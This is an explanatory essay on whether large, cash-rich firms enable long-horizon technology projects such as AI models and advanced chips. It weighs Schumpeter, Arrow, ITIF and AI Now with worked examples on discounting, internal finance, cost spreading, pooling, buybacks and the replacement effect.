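# Do Large, Rich Firms Make Ambitious Long-Term Technology Projects Possible?

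## What the dispute is about

Some technologies need funding for decades before they earn any money. The usual examples are self-driving cars, the most advanced computer chips and large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots). A technology project is *long-horizon* if someone has to fund it for about ten years or more before it can earn back its cost. Economists have argued since the 1940s about who can pay for such projects. One side holds that only large, rich firms can. The other side replies that these firms choose projects for profit and market control, and that governments, universities and small companies started or paid for much of the work.

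The answer matters to governments deciding whether to break up the largest companies. If the first side is right, doing so could deprive the public of technologies that nobody else would build. If it is wrong, governments may be tolerating a lot of private power for technologies they could have had anyway.

### The two positions

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the claim its classic form in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He argued that living standards rise over decades because new goods and methods wipe out old industries, a process he called creative destruction. Economists who look at a big company at a single moment miss this process, so they see high prices and idle capacity and conclude that the company is holding back production. In Schumpeter's view, a firm that invests for the long run needs some protection because its market can change suddenly. Patents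 and long contracts provide some. Where they fall short, the firm may charge prices that pay off its factory early, or build spare capacity to keep rivals away. Schumpeter thought many of the largest plans would never start unless the firm knew in advance that competitors would struggle to follow. He concluded that the large company had become "the most powerful engine of that progress".

He did not think that only private companies could do this. He wrote that a socialist economy would need the same breathing space, and that a central authority would have to order it.

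Historians of economics disagree about how Schumpeter came to credit large firms with innovation. *Schumpeterian hypothesis revisited* (Karbowski 2020) repeats the usual account, in which the young Schumpeter attributed innovation to new firms funded by bank credit, and the older Schumpeter attributed it to corporations with their own laboratories and profits. Langlois (2026) rejects this account and finds the later view already present in the revised 1926 edition of Schumpeter's early book. Langlois's more serious objection is to Schumpeter's belief that teams of specialists were turning innovation into a routine, which Langlois thinks was false. If Langlois is right, a steady budget and a large laboratory help innovation less than Schumpeter supposed.

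The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, makes the modern version of the claim. Its October 2025 report, *Tip of the Iceberg*, covers Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which together spent $227 billion on research and development in 2024. ITIF argues that investors expect their money back within five to ten years and that government grants run on even shorter cycles, while a company with a very profitable core business can ignore both timelines and "sustain decade-long losses". Alphabet's experimental division, X, was losing an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion a year around 2016. Microsoft has pursued one unproven design for a quantum computer since 2005. ITIF grants that the spending is "fundamentally profit driven", but holds that the benefits to competitors, universities and the public exceed what the companies keep.

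ITIF takes money from the companies it is defending. Its *Our Supporters* page names all five among donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The page is undated, so the donors in 2025 may have differed. This funding doesn't make the spending figures wrong, but it is a reason to look hard at the step from "these companies spent a lot" to "nobody else would have".

In competition law, some scholars draw on Schumpeter to argue that regulators should mostly leave innovative industries alone, since today's dominant firm may lose its market to the next invention. Katz and Shelanski, in *"Schumpeterian" Competition and Antitrust Policy in High-Tech Markets*, take this argument seriously but reject its conclusion. A practice that raises a dominant firm's profits may help it pay for research, but may also keep out the newcomer that would otherwise have replaced it.

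The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, takes the other side. It accepts much of ITIF's premise, agreeing that wealth lets the largest companies absorb losses while they look for AI products that sell. But it disputes that this is a public service. It argues that the companies have arranged to profit whichever product succeeds, because everybody has to rent computers from them. Microsoft gave the AI developer OpenAI cheap computing, and in return got billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue.

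AI Now is mostly concerned with who captures the market, while the economist Daron Acemoglu focuses on which technologies get built at all. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that technology can develop in many directions and that whoever holds power tends to pick the one that suits them. On this view, digital companies have put too much effort into replacing workers and collecting data, and too little into tools that make workers more capable. The strongest version of the counterclaim can be true even if large firms fund more long-term projects than anyone else. The objection is that they fund the projects whose gains they can keep, while others, perhaps better ones, go unfunded.

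The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that a rich company can lose money for a long time. They disagree about whether someone else could have paid for the projects and whether the companies chose them well.

### Size, market share, cash and control

Both sides talk about "big" companies, but the word can refer to at least four things: size, market share, cash and control. Size means a firm's sales, assets or number of employees. Market share is its fraction of the sales in one market, and economists call a market concentrated when a few firms hold most of the sales. Cash is the money a firm can spend on a project without first persuading anyone outside the firm. Control is the power to start, redirect or stop a project.

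A firm can have size, wealth or market power without having the others. Schumpeter pointed out that a village grocer on the Ohio River may have a true monopoly for a few days during a flood, and that a small maker of paper labels for beer bottles may have one for somewhat longer. A carmaker can employ 100,000 people yet sell only 5% of the world's new cars. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, was large enough by 2025 to sell shares to the public, but according to AI Now it was deep in debt and depended almost entirely on customers such as Microsoft.

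Control is the hardest of the four to pin down. A founder, scattered shareholders, a foundation or a state may hold it, and a company that raises outside cash often gives up some control in return. OpenAI is the obvious example. ITIF cites its training of GPT-4, which needed Microsoft's money and data centres, to show that only organisations with exceptional resources can work at this scale. But OpenAI was not itself a giant company. It ran the research with Microsoft's cash, so the example supports a claim about cash much better than a claim about size.

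Schumpeter conflated firm size with market power, as Karbowski notes. Of the researchers who tried to test his claims, some measured size and others measured market power, and this has caused a lot of needless confusion. Schumpeter did warn, however, that "mere size is neither necessary nor sufficient" for the advantages he had in mind.

The distinction also affects what a government should do. If cash is what makes these projects possible, a public fund or a patient investor could supply it. If they depend on a protected market, splitting up a dominant firm would mean losing some of them, and a rich newcomer would not make up for the loss. If control matters most, the government should look at who holds the shareholder votes.

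### Why long projects are hard to pay for

Delay is the simplest obstacle. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in fifteen years, because its owner could invest it in the meantime. Funders account for this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future money.

Suppose a project costs $1 billion a year for 15 years and then earns a steady profit for 20 years. Without discounting, it breaks even at a profit of $0.75 billion a year, since 20 such years repay the $15 billion. At a 10% discount rate, the spending compounds to about $31.8 billion by the end of year 15, while 20 years of profit at $1 billion a year are worth only about $8.5 billion at that date. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the project needs a profit of about $3.7 billion a year to break even.

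For a yearly cost C and a discount rate r, with all payments at the end of each year, the break-even profit is

C × [(1 + r)¹⁵ − 1] ÷ [1 − (1 + r)⁻²⁰].

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 received in 15 years | Yearly profit needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $0.75 billion |
| 5% | $0.48 | $1.7 billion |
| 10% | $0.24 | $3.7 billion |
| 15% | $0.12 | $7.6 billion |

The technology is the same in every row. A funder who accepts a 5% return would back a version of this project that earns $2 billion a year, while one who requires 15% would turn down a version that earns three times as much. Much of the case for large firms therefore depends on whether they accept a lower rate of return than other funders or just have more money to spend at the same rate.

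Risk raises the required profit further. If the project has a one-in-three chance of working, and the funder finds out only after spending everything, the annual profit if it succeeds has to be three times as large, or about $11.2 billion at a 10% discount rate.

In principle, an economy could spread this risk so widely that nobody would mind their share. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Kenneth Arrow (1962) imagined a market in contracts that pay out only if a particular state of the world comes about, which would let inventors sell off the risk of failure. Real economies rely on less precise tools, such as shares and insurance, which weaken the incentive to make an effort. An owner with full fire insurance takes less care to prevent fires, and a laboratory insured against failure would have less reason to succeed. Arrow saw one way to limit this problem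 within private enterprise, though he called it imperfect. A large corporation can act as "its own insurance company" by running many projects, each small relative to its revenue. Only a handful of companies are large enough for a project costing $1 billion a year to be small in this sense.

Even the one-in-three figure overstates what anyone knows at the start. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Richard Nelson (2006) concluded that his own early work and Arrow's had both treated uncertainty too neatly. In many cases the people involved had not imagined the path the research eventually took, so they could hardly have put a probability on it. A discounted cash flow calculation will still produce a number for such a project, but the number may not mean much.

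An invention can also benefit people or firms that did not pay for the research, and such a benefit is called a spillover. Appropriability is the share of the total benefit that the inventing firm can capture as profit. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) says that other firms can "free-ride" on a discovery. NIST, the American standards agency, points out that a firm deciding whether to go ahead does not count those firms' gains. If the firm in the example can keep only half of the benefit, the project has to create about $7.5 billion of value a year for the firm to get its $3.7 billion.

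Arrow argued that inventors cannot capture the full value of their discoveries because information is hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. Patents only partly solve this problem. Suppose costly tests show that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who later uses the metal for that purpose benefits from the discovery, and so does an inventor who gets from it the idea of testing related metals. No patent system could make all of them pay. The problem is worst for basic research, because its main use is in other people's research.

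In *Back to Basics*, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) tried to measure this by fitting a model of the economy to data on French firms from 2000 to 2006. They estimated that firms fail to take account of 68% of the benefits that basic research in one industry brings to others. That figure depends on their model, but the data directly show that firms active in more industries put a larger share of their research money into basic work. Nelson predicted this pattern in 1959, writing that a company with "a broad technological base" can probably use a discovery wherever it turns up. His example was the chemical company Du Pont, which let the chemist Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no product in mind, on the theory that any breakthrough in chemistry would be useful to it somewhere. Carothers's research led to nylon. Akcigit and colleagues distinguish this advantage of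 breadth from size itself.

Both sides can draw on this theory. If long projects leak and frighten investors, a broad, rich company that catches more of the benefit looks like part of the cure. Arrow himself drew a different conclusion. A firm that succeeds in keeping its knowledge to itself also stops others from using it, which is wasteful once the knowledge exists, so he wanted governments or other bodies "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" to pay for research. (He also argued that a monopolist has less to gain from inventing than a competitive industry does, which is a separate point about market share.)

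### What would count as evidence

If a large company funds a project for fifteen years and the project works, that alone is weak evidence that large firms make such projects possible. The company may have bought the project from a start-up that had other potential buyers, or stepped in after a government had paid for the riskiest years. Evidence for the claim has to show that without a large firm the technology would not exist, or would have come much later.

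The public benefit of a company finishing a project first depends on how much later others would have finished it. At a 5% discount rate, a benefit loses about 9% of its value if it arrives two years late and about 39% if it arrives ten years late. A company that finished only slightly ahead of its rivals therefore added only modestly to the public benefit.

Most of ITIF's examples do not meet this standard. Amazon's devices division lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, selling speakers at or below cost in the hope of voice-shopping revenue that never came. The loss shows that Amazon could sustain the project for years, but not that voice recognition would be worse today without it. ITIF comes closer when it argues that capital markets and grant-makers are too impatient, because if every other funder would have quit, only the large firm would be left. But in the same passage,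 ITIF notes that the internet developed over decades with government support before companies commercialised it.

Schumpeter met the problem in the case of the Aluminum Company of America, long the country's only aluminium producer. Between 1890 and 1929, the price of its basic product, adjusted for general price changes, fell to about 8.8% of its starting level, and output rose from 30 metric tons to 103,400. Schumpeter wrote that critics of the company's profits were assuming that a crowd of competing firms would have done about as well. He was right, but his own side has to assume that they would have done worse, and we can't confirm either assumption from the aluminium figures. Schumpeter more or less admitted that proof beyond doubt is impossible, because nobody can put an economy into an "experiment station".

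Some histories come close to a test. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959) reports that neither governments nor established engine makers in Britain, Germany or the United States backed the turbojet engine in its early stages. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, failed to interest the British government and turned to a small investment bank. His company, Power Jets, spent about $100,000 between 1936 and mid-1939 to show that the engine was practical. Making it fit for service cost many times as much. Power Jets lacked the money and experience for this, progress was slow, and the government took over in 1941.

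Here a small backer was enough for the first step but far from enough for the second. The second step needed a rich backer, but a state could fill that role, at least in wartime, when states spend more freely. The example also shows why one answer for a whole technology may mislead, since a large firm can be necessary for the development but not for the invention, or the other way round.

Critics who say that private control steered research badly also need some reason to think that a better project was available, that someone would have paid for it, and that it would have worked. Their case may be the harder one to make, because a project that nobody started leaves little evidence to study.

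## How cash, scale and many projects help a large firm pay for long work

A large firm may find it easier than a small one to pay for a long project because it already has the money and doesn't have to ask anyone for it. It can also apply a discovery to more products and run enough projects to survive a few failures. These advantages all come with conditions, and some depend less on the firm's size than defenders of large firms suppose.

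### Paying from the firm's own cash

*Internal finance* means paying for a project out of the firm's own profits and cash, without borrowing or selling new shares. If investors knew everything managers know, the source of the money would hardly matter, because a good project could get funding on similar terms from anyone. Hall and Lerner (2009), in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation*, review why this doesn't hold for research.

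The main reason a firm's own cash helps is that an inventor usually knows better than an investor whether a project will succeed, especially when the payoff is far away. Suppose ten firms each want $100 million. Five of the projects will be worth $180 million each and five will be worth $40 million, but investors can't tell which is which. The average project is worth $110 million, so investors will pay if they get about 91% of each one. The owner of a good project would then keep about $16 million instead of making an $80 million profit. If two of the firms with good projects are rich, they will pay for the work themselves. The remaining eight projects are then worth $92.5 million on average, which is less than they cost, so investors turn them all down, including three good ones.

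Gilbert (2006) points out in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that investors have reason to suspect that a firm spends its own money on its best ideas and asks them to fund the rest. Economists call this a lemons problem, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about.

The firm could show investors its evidence, but competitors might see it too. Hall and Lerner cite surveys in which copying a manufacturer's invention could cost 50% to 75% as much as the original work, so a copier could still save 25% to 50%. Arrow's problem with selling information therefore also applies when the buyer is a financier.

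Long research projects are even harder to fund with loans. Half or more of research spending goes to pay scientists and engineers, and a bank can't take their knowledge as collateral. Interest is also due every year, while a long project may earn nothing for a decade.

Taxes can widen the gap between a firm's own money and other people's. Let r be the return that investors require, θ the tax rate on dividends and c the tax rate on capital gains. In the formulas that Hall and Lerner give, a project paid for with new shares has to return r ÷ (1 − c), while one paid for with retained profit has to return only r(1 − θ) ÷ (1 − c), because the firm never paid that money out as a taxable dividend. If r is 10% and both tax rates are 20%, the required return is 12.5% with new shares and 10% with retained profit. (Investors who pay neither tax don't face this gap.)

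A difference of 2.5 percentage points matters a lot over a long project. In the earlier break-even example, it raises the annual profit needed from $3.7 billion to $5.4 billion. A firm with cash could therefore go ahead with a project that an equally patient firm without cash would have to drop.

Profitable firms also benefit where tax law lets them deduct research spending immediately, as it does in most rich countries, according to Hall and Lerner. At a 25% tax rate, a firm with enough taxable profit lowers that year's tax bill by $250 million for each $1 billion it spends on research. A start-up with no profit can't use the deduction yet.

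Cash removes only the extra cost of outside money, so the project still has to earn the owners' normal return. The argument also assumes that managers use what they know in the owners' interest. Hall and Lerner write that managers may instead spend spare cash on nicer offices or on making the company bigger than it should be, or, fearing for their jobs, may avoid uncertain research that shareholders would have wanted. More cash makes the wasteful spending worse and does little to reduce the caution.

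If outside money costs more, firms that depend on it should do more research when their own cash flow rises. Hall and Lerner report that between 1990 and 2004, research at young American high-technology firms depended heavily on cash flow and on selling shares to the public, while neither had much effect at mature firms. Among large British manufacturers, cash flow helped predict whether a firm did research at all, but not how much it did. Hall and Lerner conclude that the evidence that large firms face high costs in funding research is mixed, although these firms clearly prefer to use their own money.

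Defenders of large firms can argue that a mature firm may have enough cash to avoid cutting research in a bad year. American firms drew heavily on their reserves to keep research steady through the boom and bust in share prices from 1998 to 2002. Steady funding is valuable to a fifteen-year project because engineers who leave take part of the project's knowledge with them.

But the same evidence suggests that mature firms would not do much more research if their profits rose further. The firms that would do more research with extra money are mostly young ones that don't have it. The evidence is also harder to interpret because cash flow tends to rise when demand is growing, which is a good reason to do more research anyway.

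### Spreading the cost over more output

A large firm can use a discovery more times than a small one. In *Big firms have different incentives*, Clancy and Dyèvre give the example of a process that makes each car $1 cheaper to build. The process is worth $10,000 to a firm that expects to sell ten thousand cars and $1 million to a firm that expects to sell a million.

Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, used this idea to explain why larger firms within an industry do more research but seem to get less out of each dollar. They showed that firms with a real advantage in research would produce this pattern, which many economists had taken as evidence that size gives no advantage.

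In a simple version of their model, a firm has output q and spends r on research, which saves it f(r) on every unit it makes. The saving grows with r, but more and more slowly, because the firm tries its best ideas first. The firm chooses r to maximise

q·f(r) − r.

A firm should keep spending on research until the last dollar saves one dollar. If the firm makes q units and spending r on research cuts the cost of each unit by f(r), an extra dollar saves q·f′(r) in total, so the firm should stop where f′(r) = 1/q. A firm with larger output can therefore justify research that saves less per unit. If f(r) = a·ln r, where a measures how much research can achieve in the industry, then f′(r) = a/r and the best choice is r = aq, so a firm with ten times the output spends ten times as much.

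The table below uses invented figures for three carmakers, where a = $100 per car and r is in millions of dollars inside the logarithm.

| Cars sold | Research spending | Saving per car | Saving per car for each $1 million of research | Total saving for each $1 of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10 million | $230 | $23.03 | $2.30 |
| 1 million | $100 million | $461 | $4.61 | $4.61 |
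| 10 million | $1 billion | $691 | $0.69 | $6.91 |

The largest carmaker earns the most money from each research dollar because it applies every improvement to ten million cars, even though it makes only about a thirty-third as much technical progress per dollar as the smallest carmaker. Low technical progress per dollar therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a firm is wasting its research money.

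The model also provides a strong argument for scale. Ten rivals that each sold a million cars would together spend the same $1 billion as the largest firm. If they all worked on the same problems, each would save only $461 per car, and together they would pay for the same discoveries ten times. The rivals might instead try different approaches. A large firm could also back several approaches at once, but Gilbert doubts that it can fully match the rivals' variety, citing the chipmaker Intel's experience with two competing styles of processor design.

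Part of the low yield may reflect how output is counted. Larger firms do relatively more work on processes, meaning better ways to make or deliver what they already sell. Process improvements don't appear in lists of new products, and firms are less likely to patent them. Clancy and Dyèvre cite a 1994 survey of manufacturers' laboratories in which 23% of respondents thought patents were an effective way to profit from a new process, compared with 35% for a new product.

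Cost spreading favours large firms only if discoveries are hard to sell to others. Otherwise an inventor with no factory could license a cheaper process to every carmaker and earn as much from it as a large carmaker would. The firm's future output also has to be close to its present output, because a small firm that expects to grow quickly can plan to spread the cost over much more output than it has today. In a companion paper, *Firm size and the nature of innovation within industries* (1996), Cohen and Klepper argue that new processes meet these conditions better than new products do. According to Gilbert, they found a weaker link between size and research where firms often license their innovations or grow fast, as the model predicts.

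Later evidence is less clear. In *Do Large Firms Pursue More Process Innovation?*, Koo and Cozzarin (2021) used 5,077 observations from mandatory surveys of Canadian manufacturers to test whether larger firms put a greater share of their effort into process innovation. They did across manufacturing as a whole, but the results within individual industries were weak. This is a problem for the theory, which makes its prediction about firms within the same industry.

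Conglomerates are harder to defend on the basis of cost spreading, because q in the model is the output that uses the discovery, not the firm's total output. Gilbert reports that the sales of the relevant business unit explained most of the variation in process research, while the sales of the whole firm added almost nothing. If steady income from a firm's other divisions mattered much for this kind of research, total sales should have helped to explain it.

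Cost spreading also gives large firms little advantage in developing technologies that nobody sells yet. When work on self-driving cars began, no developer had any robotaxi rides over which to spread the cost. Cost spreading is better suited to the next generation of a product that a firm already makes in huge numbers, such as computer chips. A large firm that tries to invent something unrelated to its business is in much the same position as a start-up with the same prospects, except that it has more cash.

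### Running many projects at once

Arrow's idea of a large corporation as its own insurer depends on pooling, which means running enough risky projects that the failures and successes roughly even out. If each project has a 10% chance of success, a firm that runs one will probably get nothing. If it runs twenty with independent outcomes, it has about an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰), and on average it gets two.

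Running many projects doesn't raise their average return. If each project costs $1 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of paying $8 billion, it loses $200 million on average. A firm that runs twenty of them gets a more predictable return per project, but it should still expect to lose $4 billion in total.

The projects also need to be independent. Suppose all twenty need the same battery improvement, which has an even chance of arriving, and each project has a 20% chance of success if it does. Any single project still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls from 88% to 49%. A company with twenty products that all depend on one unproven technology is therefore less protected against failure than a company with twenty independent ones.

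Even where pooling works, it may not require a large firm. An investor who owns a small stake in each of twenty firms, with one project apiece, has the same 88% chance. Arrow recognised that shareholders could spread their risk this way. Gilbert applies the point to medicine, where about 70% of drug research programmes fail to earn back their cost. That is a serious risk even for a large drug company, but investors can reduce it by holding shares in several companies.

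As far as risk is concerned, therefore, pooling projects inside a firm matters only where outside finance is costly, though there it can matter a great deal. The profits from two successful projects can pay for the next twenty, and the firm doesn't have to persuade outside investors that those twenty are any good. But this is mostly the same benefit as internal finance, so treating it as a separate advantage would largely count that benefit twice.

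Managers can't spread the risk to their own careers. The head of a firm whose only project has a 10% chance of success will probably end up needing another job, and may choose safer work for that reason. In a large firm, the same person could fail and move to another project, if the firm tolerates failure.

Pooling projects within one firm can also help researchers learn. Arrow thought that research should start with a wide variety of approaches and drop the weaker ones as evidence comes in. This requires results to pass freely between projects, but competing firms have good reason to keep theirs secret, even when they have the same shareholders. In drug research, Henderson and Cockburn (1996), in *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, found that larger research efforts benefited from using knowledge across programmes as well as from sharing fixed costs. They also found that spillovers between firms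 may do much to raise productivity, so some knowledge does pass between competitors. *R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1995) reports that the cost of each newly approved drug fell as firm size rose among 12 American-owned companies, which suggests that larger firms don't get less for their research money in every industry.

Funds outside the firm can pool projects too. *Towards a Framework for a New Research Ecosystem* (Savona, Alberini et al., 2023) describes "research-backed obligations", bonds and shares backed by a collection of possible drugs. Because the collection is much safer than any one drug, its manager can sell part of it as high-quality debt to investors who would never fund a single risky drug. Venture capital funds also hold many young companies, but they usually have to return investors' money within about ten years.

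Savona and colleagues doubt that such bonds would work for Alzheimer's disease, because there are too few promising projects and each is too likely to fail. They suggest that only a well-funded body with a social purpose, such as a government agency, may be able to pay in such cases. A giant drug company would have no more Alzheimer's projects to choose from than an outside fund, so its size would not solve the problem either.

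### Factories, equipment and customers

Economists call a cost indivisible when paying part of it doesn't buy a proportional part of the result. Half a chip factory makes no chips, and a developer that can afford only half the computing for a large AI model gets a weaker model, which it can't sell as half of a strong one. Indivisible costs set a minimum on what a funder must be able to spend. They also make it harder to spread risk across projects, since $20 billion pays for twenty projects at $1 billion each but only one at $20 billion.

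In a comment on Arrow's paper, the economist C. J. Hitch recalled that before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps described the aircraft it wanted and invited companies to build prototypes with their own money. The winner got a production contract, and the other companies lost what they had spent. By the time Hitch wrote, a new aircraft or missile could cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, which was more than any aircraft company could risk.

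The government took on the risk and usually chose the winning company from drawings. Hitch was unhappy with the results because companies promised too much at the design stage, and the winner faced no further competition. The high cost did require a bigger funder, but that funder was a state, whose money came with weaker incentives.

Inventors may also be able to use expensive equipment without owning it. Arrow saw no need for the firm to be "the fundamental unit of organization in invention", and suggested that if researchers could rent equipment, funders could give contracts to individuals as well as firms. Today chip designers pay other companies to make their chips, and AI developers rent data centres. But a large organisation still has to build the factory or data centre, and the owner may demand a lot in return for its use, as Microsoft did with OpenAI.

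Besides the invention itself, a new technology needs what economists call complementary assets, such as a factory, a sales network or data from existing customers. A company that already sells millions of phones can put a new feature in next year's model, while a start-up has to build its own phone, find a partner or sell itself to a phone maker. Becker, Hottenrott and Mukherjee (2022) suggest that larger firms may be better at finding commercial uses for research.

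Complementary assets also help a firm keep more of the benefit from an invention. Gilbert notes that if imitators would have to make large investments, the inventor may have some protection even without a patent. This makes a long project more attractive to a firm that has the assets and harder for other firms to enter.

The advantage is large only if others can't easily rent or copy the asset. Anyone can hire a delivery company, but very few firms could assemble twenty years of search queries. The asset also has to fit the project. Search queries would help train a language model but wouldn't help build a fusion reactor, so a search company may be no better placed than anyone else to work on fusion.

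### What large firms do with their cash

A firm can have all of these advantages and still not start a long project. It can save its cash, use it to buy other companies or return it to shareholders. One way to return cash is a *buyback*, in which the firm buys its own shares and each remaining share then represents a larger part of the company. Hall and Lerner describe an ideal experiment in which firms would receive extra cash for reasons unrelated to their business, and economists would observe whether they invested it or passed it on to shareholders. They say true experiments of this kind are lacking.

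Company buyouts are a rough test of whether research depends on spare cash, because the new owners usually load the firm with debt, and the payments use that cash up. Hall and Lerner cite a study of 495 buyouts that found no fall in patenting. Later researchers cited the firms' new patents more often, and the firms concentrated on their most important areas. However, the buyouts of the 1980s mostly avoided industries that depended on research, and research-intensive firms that did carry heavy debt suffered more than others when they got into trouble. The evidence is a reason to doubt that all of a firm's spare cash protects research, but it doesn't show how heavy debt would affect the largest laboratories.

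The recent accounts of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle show how quickly very rich firms can change how they use their money. *Five Tech Giants Including Microsoft Slash Buybacks by 80 Percent Over AI Spending* (Li, 2026; in Chinese) is the source of the figures below, except for the two marked "about", which are calculated from the others. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as factories, data centres and chips. Free cash flow is the cash from a firm's operations that remains after this spending.

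| Five companies together | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | about $421 billion | $542.9 billion |
| Capital expenditure | about $277 billion | $556.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $143.5 billion | −$14.0 billion |
| Dividends | $33.9 billion | $37.0 billion |
| Buybacks | $81.8 billion | $13.6 billion |

Alphabet and Meta spent $66.5 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. They had plenty of cash in both years, but in 2026 they wanted to build far more data centres for AI, and much of the money that had been going to shareholders went there instead. So the companies could have spent the 2025 buyback money on long projects but chose to give it to shareholders.

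By 2026 even these companies were spending about $65 billion more on capital expenditure, dividends and buybacks than their operations brought in, and they had to cover the gap from savings, loans or new shares. This is consistent with Hall and Lerner's account of why outside money is expensive for research, because a lender can seize a data centre, and these firms' large profits from other businesses reassure lenders and investors. Capital expenditure is therefore a poor measure of willingness to fund long research, since lenders will help pay for buildings and chips much more readily than for an unproven idea.

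Accounting rules may also discourage managers from funding research. A buyback raises earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares, even if profit stays the same. According to figures from the bank ING that Li reports, Alphabet cut its number of shares by 9.5% between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025, which added about 2% a year to its earnings per share. Research usually lowers earnings per share at first, because firms subtract its full cost from profit in the year they spend the money, whereas they spread the cost of a data centre over several years. A manager who wants good earnings this year therefore has a reason to prefer a buyback or a data centre to a laboratory. Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at the bank JPMorgan, told clients in October 2026 that investors focus far more on earnings per share than on free cash flow.

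## Whether a dominant firm gains from innovating

A firm with plenty of cash also needs a reason to spend it on new technology. Its incentive is the difference between the profit it would earn with an invention and the profit it would earn without it. A dominant firm already earns a lot without the invention, so it may see little reason to invest. But it may invest heavily if it would lose a lot when a competitor gets the invention. Which motive is stronger depends mainly on how secure the firm's position is.

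### The replacement effect

A numerical example illustrates Arrow's argument that a monopolist has less to gain from inventing. Suppose buyers take Q million units of a product a year when the price is P = 100 − Q dollars. Each unit costs $60 to make, and an invention would cut that to $50.

A monopolist that nobody can challenge does best by charging $80. It sells 20 million units and earns a profit of $400 million a year. With the invention it would charge $75, sell 25 million units and earn $625 million, so the invention is worth $225 million a year to it.

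If many firms make the product instead, competition holds the price at $60. Customers buy 40 million units a year, and no firm makes a profit. An inventor with exclusive rights to the cheaper method can charge just under $60, take the whole market and earn about $10 per unit, or about $400 million a year. If the research costs the equivalent of $300 million a year, this inventor will pay for it and the monopolist won't.

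Economists call the monopolist's weaker motive the *replacement effect*, because the new profit partly replaces profit the firm already had. The monopolist in the example also saves $10 per unit on fewer units, because it was selling only half as much as a competitive industry would to keep its price up. Large output makes research more worthwhile, as Cohen and Klepper argued, but a monopolist may be holding its output down.

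Arrow saw one possible advantage for the monopolist, which may lose less of the invention's value to imitators. If imitators took more than 44% of the competitive inventor's $400 million, the monopolist would have the stronger motive to innovate.

The proof also assumes that nobody else can invent. Arrow considered a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can challenge with their own inventions, closer to competition than to monopoly. New products constantly threaten the large firms Schumpeter described, so most of their monopolies are temporary in this sense, and he and Arrow disagree less than textbooks tend to suggest.

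### When a newcomer might get the invention first

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered what happens when an incumbent, a firm already in the market, competes with a newcomer for a patent. In the example, if the newcomer won the patent, it would charge just under $60 and earn $400 million a year, and the incumbent would earn nothing. If the incumbent won, it would earn $625 million a year. The incumbent should therefore be willing to pay up to $625 million a year for the patent, and the newcomer only $400 million.

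The threat of entry gives a monopolist more reason to innovate. A secure monopolist compares the $625 million it would earn with the invention to the $400 million it already earns, while a threatened one compares it to zero. The threatened monopolist can outbid the newcomer because one monopolist earns more than two competing firms earn together. But after paying slightly more than $400 million for the invention, it keeps less than $225 million, well below what it earned before the invention.

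The size of the invention matters too. The table applies the same demand to four inventions, each starting from a unit cost of $60.

| Unit cost with the invention | Value to a secure monopolist | Value to a newcomer, or to an inventor in a competitive market | Value to an incumbent certain to lose its market otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $59 | $20 million | $40 million | $420 million |
| $50 | $225 million | $400 million | $625 million |
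| $20 | $1,200 million | $1,600 million | $1,600 million |
| $10 | $1,625 million | $2,025 million | $2,025 million |

A threatened incumbent will pay far more than a newcomer for a small improvement, but no more for a very large one. Once the unit cost falls to $20, the newcomer can charge the full monopoly price without being undercut by a firm using the old method. Arrow called such an invention *drastic*. Many long-horizon projects aim at drastic inventions, and the Gilbert–Newbery argument does not imply that incumbents have a special motive to pursue them.

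The replacement effect also matters less for very large inventions, because the secure monopolist can never lose more than its old $400 million. It values the smallest invention in the table at about half of what a newcomer would, and the largest at 80%. If imitators took 20% of a competitive inventor's profit from the largest invention, that invention would be worth more to the monopolist than to the competitive inventor. Ruble (2017), in *Competition, innovation incentives and the ex ante conservation of capital*, similarly finds with a preliminary model that a monopolist values a sufficiently pioneering idea more highly than a competitive firm does if patents expire or imitation is possible.

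Real incumbents seldom know whether a newcomer will succeed. Let p be the chance that a newcomer gets the $50 method if the incumbent doesn't. The invention is then worth

625 − (1 − p) × 400 = 225 + 400p

million dollars a year to the incumbent. This exceeds the newcomer's $400 million only if p is above about 44%. For the method that cuts the cost to $10, the value is 1,625 + 400p, which stays below the newcomer's $2,025 million unless entry is certain.

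Jennifer Reinganum built a fuller model in 1983, in which research spending makes a discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. According to Gilbert, she found that the incumbent invests less than its challenger when the invention is drastic. He adds that for smaller inventions, the incumbent may invest more than twice as fast as the challenger if the old technology is a close substitute for the new one.

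A dominant firm's incentive to start a long project also depends on whether it expects its current profit to last until the project is finished. If it expects newcomers to take that profit within fifteen years anyway, it gives up little by replacing its own product. The replacement effect is strongest for a firm that believes, rightly or wrongly, that its position is permanent.

### Buying an invention without using it

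A firm that wins a patent doesn't have to use it. Suppose the $50 method needs a new factory that costs the equivalent of $300 million a year. The incumbent would gain only $225 million from using the method, so it would keep its old factory. It would still pay up to $400 million for the patent to stop a newcomer from taking its market. The newcomer would also need a new factory, so it would offer at most $100 million. The incumbent would win the patent, shelve the invention and keep charging $80 for a product the newcomer would have sold for just under $60.

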